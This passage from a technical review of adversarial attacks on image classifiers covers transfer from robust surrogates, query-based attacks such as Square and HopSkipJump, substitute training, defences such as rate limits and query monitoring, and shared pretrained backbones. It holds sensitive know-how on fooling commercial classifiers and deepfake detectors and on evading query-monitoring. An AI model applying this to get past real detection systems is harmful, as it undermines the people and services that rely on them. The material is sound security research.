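The main evidence comes from classifiers trained on perturbed images with wrong labels and tested on images rebuilt from robust models. Classifiers trained with random labels reached 21–23% accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing. Leakage of robust features could explain some of that accuracy, so the researchers repeated the test with fixed wrong labels, where leakage is too weak to help.

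With fixed labels, accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images was only 11–14%. On ImageNet-9, a set of small ImageNet pictures in nine classes, it was 22–24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. The visible content should push accuracy below chance, so even the CIFAR-10 result is some evidence, but the main evidence is the ImageNet-9 result. The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. This is doubtful when the images are rebuilt from a model trained at 1/16, because such a model can still use fairly fragile features. On ImageNet-9, however, the result was much the same for a model trained at 1.

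If the claim is right, the division between robust and non-robust features still holds as a definition, because Ilyas and colleagues apply it to functions of an image. A function that responds to a dog's outline can survive an attack even if one that responds to a detail of the same dog doesn't. But the contents of a photograph can't be divided in the same way, so nobody could delete the non-robust features from a picture of a dog without changing the dog. It also becomes harder to say whether a network has learned a fragile feature or is using a robust pattern in a fragile way, the distinction Nakkiran thought the definition missed.

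The budget also determines which features count as fragile, so robustness looks more like a scale than two categories. That makes the rise and fall in transfer easier to understand than if adversarial training simply replaced one kind of feature with the other.

### A smoother loss and less similar gradients

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall in transfer without counting features. It argues that adversarial training helps transfer by making the surrogate's loss smoother, but hurts it by making the surrogate's gradients less aligned with the target's.

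They measure smoothness with the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how fast the input gradient changes as the image changes. Its largest eigenvalue, σ, is the curvature in the sharpest direction, so a smaller average σ means a smoother model. They measure gradient similarity with the same cosine as Demontis and colleagues, averaged over unmodified images.

Adversarial training should reduce σ. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus the extra loss an attacker can cause. If the ordinary loss is at a local minimum at x, its slope there is zero, and for a small L2 budget ε the extra loss is

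max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ½ σ ε²

Training thus penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget. This derivation is only a guide, because real images rarely sit exactly at a minimum, where the gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to start in, but the measurements agree with it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, σ dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually. Transfer would therefore improve while the surrogate is quickly becoming smoother and get worse once larger budgets add little smoothness.

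If the surrogate's loss surface curves sharply, its gradient may soon point in a direction that raises only the surrogate's loss. A smoother surface makes it more likely that a direction that raises both models' losses at the start will still do so at the edge of the perturbation budget.

The data fit this reading. Across CIFAR-10 surrogates trained in many ways, the correlation between smoothness and untargeted success against a ResNet-50 rose from 0.54 at an attack budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. The correlation for gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76 over the same range. Together, the two measures accounted for 77–92% of the variation in success on CIFAR-10 and 69–85% on ImageNette, depending on the target and the budget. The surrogate's accuracy on clean images hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer, after correcting an error in their first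 proof. The measurements are more informative than the bound, because it depends on the least similar pair of gradients in the data.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the overlap explanation, which predicts, as in the invented example above, that slight adversarial training will bring the surrogate's gradient closer to a standard target's. For a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between their gradients was 0.141 with standard training and 0.139 after adversarial training at a budget of 0.01. Similarity didn't rise, so the benefit of slight robustness for this pair can't come from better alignment at the original image. The two networks might still share features that matter only after larger changes to the image, which the tests by Springer and colleagues allow and so would detect.

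Label smoothing shows that a smoother loss isn't enough for good transfer either. This method trains a network on slightly uncertain labels, such as 90% "cat" with the rest spread over the other classes. It made the loss smoother on both datasets, but it also cut the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and VGG-16's to 0.047, and the success rate of untargeted attacks on VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to under 47%. Training on blended or patched-together images also reduced gradient similarity and transfer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradients become less similar whenever a surrogate trains on data unlike the target's, and they suggest that adversarial training has this effect because many of its perturbed images look unlike natural data.

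That hypothesis covers more cases than an explanation based on the loss of non-robust features, but the two are compatible. Changing the training data can change which features a network learns, and a surrogate that ignores features the target uses will have a different gradient from the target's.

### Combining training methods

If smoothness and similarity both matter, an attacker should look for training that improves both. Penalising the size of the input gradient, either for the loss or for the raw class scores, gave the smoothest surrogates. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the network's parameters instead of the image. At each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Training therefore favours parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss.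 SAM produced only modest gains in smoothness, but it raised the cosine similarity with VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196.

The table gives average success for targeted PGD at 8/255 against four standard networks, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.1% | 10.0% |
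| Adversarial training | 60.3% | 28.3% |
| Penalty on loss gradient | 68.5% | 41.2% |
| Penalty on score gradients | 77.7% | 45.8% |
| SAM | 77.7% | 24.7% |
| SAM and loss-gradient penalty | 80.0% | 52.7% |
| SAM and score-gradient penalty | 87.0% | 52.1% |

Both combinations did better on average than either of their parts, as the two-factor explanation predicts. The ImageNette figures are less certain, because success against a single target sometimes varied by more than ten points between training runs. Several methods that use no adversarial images made better surrogates than adversarial training did on both datasets.

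Attack success against commercial image classifiers also rose and then fell as the surrogate's adversarial training budget increased. Untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255 succeeded against Alibaba's service 52.2% of the time with a standard ImageNette surrogate, 82.6% with one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1, and 60.0% with one trained at 5. Against Amazon's service, the success rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0%. A surrogate trained using SAM with a loss-gradient penalty reached 93.4% against Alibaba and 28.4% against Amazon.

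### Early stopping

Attackers can also improve a surrogate by stopping its training early. One popular explanation is that networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, so a half-trained surrogate relies mainly on robust features. If this is right, early stopping works for much the same reason as slight adversarial training.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested this with the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had made. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and used it throughout training to attack ten ordinary networks. If the explanation were right, transfer from the non-robust surrogate should have improved as training went on, while transfer from the robust one declined. Instead, transfer from both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 of 150 and then fell, as did transfer from a surrogate trained on the original images.

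They also reversed the test, using an ordinary surrogate to attack networks trained on the robust version and on three non-robust ones. The surrogate worked best against all four at the same stage of its training. If it had learned mainly robust features at that stage, it should have lost its advantage against the networks trained to use non-robust ones.

This is good evidence against a simple exchange of robust features for non-robust ones during training, but weaker evidence about features in general. Networks trained on the robust dataset are only partly robust, so neither surrogate was a pure example of its kind. Gubri and colleagues also treat higher transfer as a sign that two networks represent images more similarly, but the work on smoothness suggests that transfer can improve without greater similarity. The features a network learns early, whether robust or not, might also be more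 common among networks than those it learns late.

Their own explanation is based on sharpness in parameter space, which is how quickly the training loss rises when the network's parameters change slightly. Zhang and colleagues instead measured smoothness with respect to changes in the image. In the standard schedule, the learning rate (the size of each training update) falls tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. Immediately after each fall, sharpness dropped and transfer peaked. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer declined.

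To check whether the number of epochs was responsible for the peak, Gubri and colleagues moved the drop in learning rate to epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak moved with the drop each time, though it was smaller at epoch 25. When the learning rate stayed constant, there was no peak. This is fairly strong evidence that the benefit of early stopping is linked to the learning rate. The evidence for a link to sharpness is weaker, because a network's accuracy also usually jumps when the learning rate drops.

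SAM provides a more direct test because it is designed to find flat regions. Attacks transferred best when SAM moved the parameters a distance of 0.3, six times the original setting. On ImageNet, this lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 67.9%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training, so higher accuracy can't explain the better transfer. Stronger weight decay made transfer worse, so not every kind of regularisation helps. The table shows average attack success against ten networks at 4/255, using ResNet-50 surrogates, and the training compute relative to an ordinary full run.

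| Surrogate's training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost (ImageNet, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1, 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77, 0.36 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4, 8 |
| SAM with the larger distance | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2, 2 |

Slight adversarial training may work partly by making the surrogate flatter in parameter space, since adversarially trained networks also tend to be flatter. But early stopping gained 14 points on CIFAR-10 and only 2 on ImageNet, while slight adversarial training gained 6 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. This reversal would be odd if both methods worked only by making the surrogate flatter, or only by leaving it with more robust features.

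## Attacks that query the target

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and the target respond to the same changes. An attacker who can submit images to the target and see its outputs can measure which changes affect it, so it matters less if the two models use different features. Score-based attacks use the target's confidence score for each class. Label-only attacks, also called hard-label or decision-based attacks, use only the top label. Both can need thousands of queries for one image, and the target's operator can see every query.

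### The cost of estimating a gradient

PGD needs the target's input gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the parameters but can measure from the scores. Let L be the loss calculated from the scores, and let eᵢ be an image with a 1 at value i and zeros everywhere else. Raising value i by a small amount h, then lowering it by h, gives the central difference

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

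Estimating the gradient by raising and lowering each value in turn takes two queries per value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one estimate takes 301,056 queries. The gradient changes as the image is modified and must be estimated again at each step, so ten steps of PGD would take about three million queries. The attacker could nearly halve that number by comparing every raised value with the same unmodified image, but the estimates would be less accurate.

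*ZOO* (2017) calculated that estimating one full gradient for Inception v3, which takes large images, would require 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds a query, a single step would take about three hours. ZOO's attack therefore estimates the slope for only a few pixel values at a time, updates them immediately, and concentrates on the pixels that seem to matter most. Even so, *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) estimates that attacking an ImageNet classifier this way takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

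They also found that the attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. In one test they gave the one-step sign attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient values and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, or about 13 pixel levels, the classifier still got more than 60% of images wrong. (That figure may include some images the classifier already got wrong without the attack.) By the first-order formula for L∞ attacks, such a perturbation raises the loss by only about a fifth as much as one with every sign correct, but that was evidently enough on most images.

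### Random directions and random search

If a rough gradient will do, the attacker can measure slopes along a few random directions instead of along every pixel value. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws n random directions uᵢ, queries the target a short distance σ either way along each, and computes

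ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The sum weights each direction by how steeply the loss rises along it. When the number of directions n is much smaller than the number of values d, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n/d). For a 224 by 224 image, 50 directions take 100 queries and give a cosine of about 0.018. This is seven times the typical cosine for a random guess, and the errors partly cancel over many steps.

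PGD with this estimate made Inception v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label on 99.2% of images at ε = 0.05. The whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed for a single full central-difference estimate on that network.

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, so any real improvement must come from prior knowledge. The paper's attack, Bandits, uses the facts that gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. In an untargeted test, Bandits failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed an average of 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

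Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It makes a random change, queries the target once, and keeps the change if it helped. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this very efficient under an L∞ budget:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering its colour values by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset the change inside it to +ε or −ε, separately for each colour.
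3. Query the target and keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the runner-up.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each of the first squares covers 5% of the image, so it is about 50 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 photograph. The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks on three standard ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter, an earlier attack, searches for the sign of each gradient entry.

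| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square | 197 | 73 | 31 |

These averages include only successful attacks, but Square failed on no more than 0.3% of images. Its median on VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

The square shape also reduces the number of queries needed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with independent signs, the average for ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. They explain that convolutional filters respond to small patches, so a solid square fully affects more filters than scattered pixels do. Square Attack therefore also exploits a weakness that many networks share, but without using a surrogate.

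Square Attack never uses a gradient, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats PGD. This happened with one of the networks that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on MNIST against L∞ changes. Against L2 changes of size up to 2.5, the network kept 36.0% accuracy under PGD with full access and 100 restarts, but 2.4% under Square Attack with 10,000 queries and no access to the parameters.

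### When the target returns only a label

Both approaches rely on seeing small changes in the scores. A label changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary, so almost every small change to an ordinary photograph leaves it the same, and the attacker learns nothing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes the resulting problem as having a discontinuous objective.

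Label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and moving it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), follows the decision boundary by trying random steps and rejecting those that restore the correct label.

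*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses the queries more systematically. A binary search between a misclassified image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary. The attack then tries many tiny random steps from that point and checks which side of the boundary each one lands on. It adds up the directions that kept the wrong label and subtracts those that didn't, which gives a direction pointing roughly straight away from the boundary. The attack moves that way, then searches back towards the original. It uses 100 random steps in the first round and more in later ones.

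The paper reports tests of both attacks on a standard ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The table shows the median size of the largest change to any value, converted to pixel levels out of 255.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 67 | 60 | 8 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 15 | 4 | 2 |
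| Boundary Attack, targeted | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 84 | 56 | 23 |

HopSkipJump's untargeted attacks had a median change of 4.3 levels after 5,000 queries, so slightly under half of them would count as successes at 4/255. Targeted attacks were much harder, and even after 20,000 queries their median change was larger than the generous budget of 16/255.

The 2018 study that used NES gives a cleaner measure of how much the scores help an attacker, because it tested attacks on the same Inception v3 network with three levels of access to the model's output. All the attacks were targeted, with ε = 0.05.

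| What the target returns | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With only labels available, Ilyas and colleagues had to estimate a score by adding random noise to the image many times and checking how often the model still returned the chosen label. This explains most of the 230-fold increase in queries. HopSkipJump came a year later and uses queries more efficiently, so 2.7 million is no longer a fair estimate of how many queries a label-only attack needs.

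Label-only attacks are still improving. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a CLIP-based model. One of its two attacks uses a surrogate model as well as queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides methods in the field by whether they use a surrogate.

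### Starting from a surrogate's gradient

A surrogate's gradient is another kind of prior knowledge, and hybrid attacks use it to choose their queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Hybrids did best both among attacks that use the target's scores, where MCG came first and PRGF was close behind, and among those that use only its labels, where CISA came first. Among score-based attacks without a surrogate, Square was the best of the random-search methods.

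The rough formula for random directions shows how much a surrogate can save. Reaching a cosine of √(n/d) takes 2n queries. A surrogate gradient whose cosine with the target's is cos θ therefore gives the attacker, for nothing, what would otherwise cost about

2d · cos²θ

queries. For a 224 by 224 image, 2d is 301,056, the price of the full gradient. A cosine of 0.2 is then worth about 12,000 queries at each step, while a cosine of 0.02 is worth about 120. Because the cosine is squared, a surrogate that is ten times less aligned saves a hundred times fewer queries.

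Standard and robust models should align poorly if they use different features, and *BlackboxBench* offers some direct evidence that they do. It took the Fourier transform of the input gradients of three standard networks and their adversarially trained counterparts. The standard networks were sensitive to most frequencies but insensitive to others, including the very lowest. The adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to these other frequencies. A perturbation built on a standard surrogate would therefore change the input little at the frequencies to which a robust target is most sensitive.

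Consistent with this, Djilani and colleagues found that the hybrid attacks BASES and TREMBA, when using standard surrogates, did much worse against a robust ResNet-50 than Square, which uses no surrogate.

This seems to be partly due to how these two attacks work. BASES uses its queries only to adjust each surrogate's weight, and TREMBA searches a small space learned from its surrogates. If none of the surrogates is sensitive to what the robust target uses, the useful directions may lie outside the search space, and more queries won't find them. That would explain why quadrupling the computation barely helped.

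A hybrid attack that uses the surrogate only for a first guess can correct that guess using the target's outputs. MCG, which uses its surrogates to help estimate the target's gradient, lost only 10–15% of its success rate against the defences in *BlackboxBench*. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the *BlackboxBench* test used targeted attacks and allowed tens of thousands of queries.

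### Spending queries on a better surrogate

An attacker can also use the queries to train a surrogate that imitates the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) proposed this method. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, queries the target for their labels, and trains the surrogate on the results. The attacker then makes a new input from each old one by shifting it in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, queries the target for the new labels, and trains the surrogate again. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the aim as copying the target's decision boundaries rather than getting the highest accuracy.

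Each round doubles the training set, so n starting inputs and ρ rounds take n · 2^ρ queries. With 100 inputs and nine rounds, that is 51,200. Papernot and colleagues reduced the total by letting the set double for only the first σ rounds, then adding a fixed number κ of randomly chosen new inputs in each later round, which takes

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

queries. If the doubling stops after three rounds and each later round adds 400 inputs, the same nine rounds take 3,200.

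The main advantage of training a surrogate is that it can then be used to attack any number of images without new queries, whereas NES and Square need new queries for every image. The target can also be any kind of classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that only the surrogate has to be differentiable, so the method works even on decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

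The drawback of substitute training is that the final attack still has to transfer. *ZOO* reports that its direct attack did significantly better than substitute training, and argues that substitute training had been shown to work only on small networks and would scale poorly to ImageNet.

Robust targets probably make this worse. Ordinary training on the target's labels teaches the surrogate which answers to give, but doesn't penalise fragile ways of reaching them. The surrogate would therefore probably be fragile even if the target is robust, as LGV's retrained copies of a robust network were. The attacker could adversarially train the surrogate on those labels, but public robust models offer much of the same benefit without any queries.

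### Does a robust target force the attacker to query?

Attacks from standard surrogates almost always fail on robust models, but an attacker can avoid querying the target by using another robust model as the surrogate, even one that isn't a close copy of the target. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on Swin-L, the Ghost attack used a robust convolutional surrogate and no queries, and it succeeded almost as often as Square, which queries the target (8.2% against 8.7%).

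Queries helped more against the weaker ResNet-18, but even there Square fell far short of AutoAttack, which has full access to the model. The gap depends on the number of queries, though. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square on an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, allowing 20,000 queries per run and up to 50 runs per image. Square reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best full-access attack known at the time. On a second robust MNIST network, Square reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the previous best of 93.33%.

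A million queries per image is far more than most attackers could make, and MNIST images are small, with only 784 values each. But the result suggests that an attacker limited to queries can find the same weaknesses in a robust model as an attacker with full access, though more slowly.

*BlackboxBench* found robust ImageNet models more vulnerable. Two label-only attacks, SFA and RayS, achieved targeted success rates above 70% against every defence it tested, including two adversarially trained ResNets. These rates are higher than AutoAttack's untargeted success rate against any of the robust models tested by Djilani and colleagues. Label-only attacks are unlikely to be stronger than attacks with full access to the model under equal conditions, so the difference suggests that *BlackboxBench* used a larger perturbation budget or weaker robust models.

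The paper also found that the average number of queries was about the same for adversarially trained models as for a standard ResNet-50, although far fewer attacks succeeded. The average leaves out failed attacks, so it mostly reflects the images that were easy to attack and doesn't show that robust models take no more queries to attack.

### Defences against querying

A query attack takes time and leaves a record, which gives the target's operator several ways to interfere, whereas a pure transfer attack may send the target only the finished image.

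The simplest defences are charging for queries and limiting their rate. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of a commercial image-screening service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their label-only attack, which needs 2.7 million queries, would cost about $6,500, while the score-based attack, which needs 11,550, would cost about $22. At a limit of one query per second, the label-only attack would take a month and the score-based attack just over three hours. Neither defence would do much against an attack that needs 73 queries, and an attacker with several accounts could get round per-account limits.

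Returning less information has a larger effect. Without the scores, the median attack on Inception v3 needed more than 200 times as many queries. SignFlip, which uses only labels, was also much less successful than Square against the robust ResNet-50. But honest users may need the scores, and better label-only attacks have steadily reduced this protection.

The operator could also keep a record of recent inputs and flag long runs of near-copies. Every image that Square submits is within ε of the same original, so any two of them differ by at most 2ε in any pixel value. HopSkipJump's random steps cluster even more tightly around one point. An attacker might respond by spreading the queries over time and accounts, or by disguising the copies with crops and rotations. Substitute training would be harder to detect, because its queries needn't centre on one image.

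Random noise makes small differences between answers harder to measure. Suppose a change to the image alters the score by 0.001, and the defender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each answer. The attacker would have to repeat each query about 200 times to reduce the noise in the average difference to the size of the effect. This slows the attack but doesn't remove the weakness. *BlackboxBench* tested RND, a defence that adds noise to the submitted images, and found that attacks needed more queries but had the same or slightly lower success rates.

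A defence called AAA alters the scores to mislead the attacker without changing the top label. It requires no retraining, and in *BlackboxBench* it markedly reduced the success of score-based attacks. It does not protect against attacks that ignore the scores.

Many of these gains shrink when the attacker knows about the defence. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple preprocessing, such as resizing the images, made attacks about seven times less effective, until the researchers designed attacks that accounted for the preprocessing and easily overcame it.

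A defence can also look strong because the test used an unsuitable attack. An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which keeps raw class scores small, had 65.7% accuracy under the SignHunter attack at ε = 0.3. The Square attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.6%.

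## Shared pretraining and transfer

Developers often fine-tune a public pretrained model for their own task because training from scratch costs far more. An attacker can download the same pretrained model and build a surrogate from it. The surrogate and the target may then use the same non-robust features because both inherited them from the pretrained model, rather than each learning them from similar data.

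Attacks should transfer more easily between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but this transfer is weaker evidence for the non-robust-features account, which has to explain why separately trained models make the same mistakes. The fine-tuned models could have inherited a meaningless quirk as easily as a useful feature. For example, Nakkiran's modified attack, which fooled one network and almost no others, would presumably also fool lightly fine-tuned copies of that network.

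### What fine-tuned models inherit

*ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) compares ResNet-18 classifiers trained from scratch on seven datasets with classifiers fine-tuned from an ImageNet model. The datasets include pet photographs, CIFAR-10, and noisy pictures of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a direct ten-step PGD attack.

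| Training | Pets | CIFAR-10 | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 60.6%, 40.2% | 95.4%, 57.3% | 100%, 99.9% |
| Pretrained, last layer retrained | 86.5%, 3.4% | 78.5%, 0.0% | 59.6%, 0.0% |
| Pretrained, all layers retrained | 89.8%, 15.7% | 95.5%, 1.3% | 99.9%, 2.9% |
| Robustly pretrained, all layers retrained | 86.0%, 75.4% | 95.8%, 66.1% | 99.9%, 99.3% |

Pretraining greatly improved accuracy on clean pet photographs but made the classifier much easier to attack. On the letters, it did not improve accuracy, and it destroyed the classifier's almost perfect robustness.

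To find the source of the weakness, the researchers used only the original ImageNet model to make a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. It sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers but barely affected those trained from scratch. Both kinds had learned the same target task, so the difference suggests that the fine-tuned classifiers retained the weakness from pretraining.

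The results on letters also suggest that the classifiers inherited useful patterns. The ImageNet model, with only its last layer retrained, recognised 59.6% of letters, compared with about 4% for guessing, and the attack made every correct answer wrong. Those predictions must have depended on patterns that carry information about letters but can be reversed by a small change. As with Nakkiran's objection, though, the network might be using a robust pattern in a fragile way.

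Fine-tuned models also inherit robustness. When the ImageNet model was adversarially trained, the pet classifier had 75.4% accuracy under attack after ordinary fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tunes a public robust model, an attacker can still download that model and use it as a surrogate.

### Attacks from a known backbone

A backbone is the pretrained network that a developer keeps when adding new classification layers. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied an attacker who knows which public backbone the target uses but may not know how the developer fine-tuned it. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 backbones, most of them ResNets and all pretrained without labels. The classifiers varied in three ways:

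- the dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds or flowers),
- whether training changed the whole network or only the new layers,
- whether there were one or three new layers.

Each classifier was attacked using adversarial examples built on the others with the same backbone. Across about 20,000 comparisons, attacks lost the most effectiveness when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had retrained the whole network. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and the number of new layers hardly mattered.

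When the developer trained only the new layers, attacks built on surrogate models worked nearly as well as direct attacks. Retraining the whole network made the surrogate attacks much less effective, and knowing more about the target then barely helped the attacker, as one would expect if fine-tuning gradually replaces what a model learned in pretraining.

The researchers also tried an attack that uses no classifier at all. It runs PGD on the backbone B to maximise

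1 − cos( B(x + δ), B(x) )

which pushes the backbone's output for the altered image away from its output for the original. (The attack has to start from a random point, because at the original image the cosine is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero.) This did better than almost all the surrogates, whatever the fine-tuning, and often came close to a direct attack. A surrogate's attack aims at the weak points of one particular classifier, while this one disturbs everything the backbone computes, so it probably depends less on what the developer put on top.

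Arakelyan and colleagues also report beating Square, a strong query attack, but they allowed it only ten queries per image. In its designers' tests, Square used an average of 73 queries on a standard ResNet-50. Arakelyan and colleagues' success rate also counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the target model would have made without the attack. This probably inflates some figures, such as the 88–90% on CIFAR-10 for backbones pretrained to add colour to photographs.

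They conclude that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the target. They compared the backbone attack with attacks from surrogates that matched the target in everything but batch size. But those surrogates were also built from the target's backbone, so the test shows only that knowing the fine-tuning recipe adds little once the attacker has the backbone. The study also doesn't measure how much sharing a backbone adds to transfer, because it includes no pairs of models without a shared backbone.

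### Sixty deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) did include such pairs. Its 60 detectors were trained to tell real faces from manipulated ones, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth covered all four.

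For each detector, they then altered 2,000 manipulated images, within an L∞ budget of 8/255, so that the detector would accept them as real. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack, CW-EOT, which searches for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise. Success rates count only images that the target had correctly flagged beforehand.

For each property, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points.

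| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains are statistically significant. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between models, though they didn't measure gradients or internal features. Perhaps a perturbation that has to survive rotation and noise depends less on the details of one architecture and more on patterns learned from data.

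Inherited weights explain only part of the effect of pretraining. Two detectors with different architectures can't start from the same weights, even if both were pretrained on ImageNet. By the study's design, 750 of the 870 comparisons behind the pretraining figures involve different architectures. Even if the other 120 had each shown the maximum gain of 100 points, they would account for less than 14 of the 21.3 points under CW-EOT. At least a third of that effect must therefore come from models that were pretrained separately but in similar ways, which supports the original premise that such models learn similar features.

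The same calculation is inconclusive for AutoAttack, because inherited weights could account for all 9.4 points. The researchers have released the results for every pair, so readers could check this directly.

### Low transfer without robustness

None of the 60 detectors had adversarial training, and direct attacks fooled them more than 99% of the time on average. Transfer attacks, however, succeeded on average only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. Testing one of these detectors with a single badly matched surrogate could easily have made it look robust.

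To show how much the choice of surrogate matters, Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any eligible surrogate, with either attack, produced a version that fooled the target. They excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. The average success rate was still 64.5%.

An attacker couldn't expect to reach 64.5% with one blind attempt. That figure draws on 60 to 80 altered versions of each image, and the attacker would have to submit many of them or learn from the target which one worked. The rule also allowed surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, so the figure doesn't measure transfer between unrelated models. But the warning that low transfer may reflect a poor surrogate is well supported, and it applies to robust targets too. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the success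 rate against robust models was about five times higher when the attacker used robust surrogates.

### CLIP models that resist one another

CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, comes in several versions with different image encoder architectures. OpenAI pretrained each version separately on the same images and captions. If non-robust features depended only on the data, attacks should transfer well between these versions.

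Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that ordinary attacks mostly don't transfer between versions of CLIP. They attacked one version using ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255 and tested the resulting images on others, none of which had adversarial training. The accuracy of the ViT-B/32 version, a vision transformer, fell by no more than 20% on several datasets. When they attacked ViT-B/32 with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, the other versions kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. ALIGN, a separate model that also learns from images and captions, lost at most four percentage points of accuracy on any of seven datasets when tested on images made by attacking CLIP.

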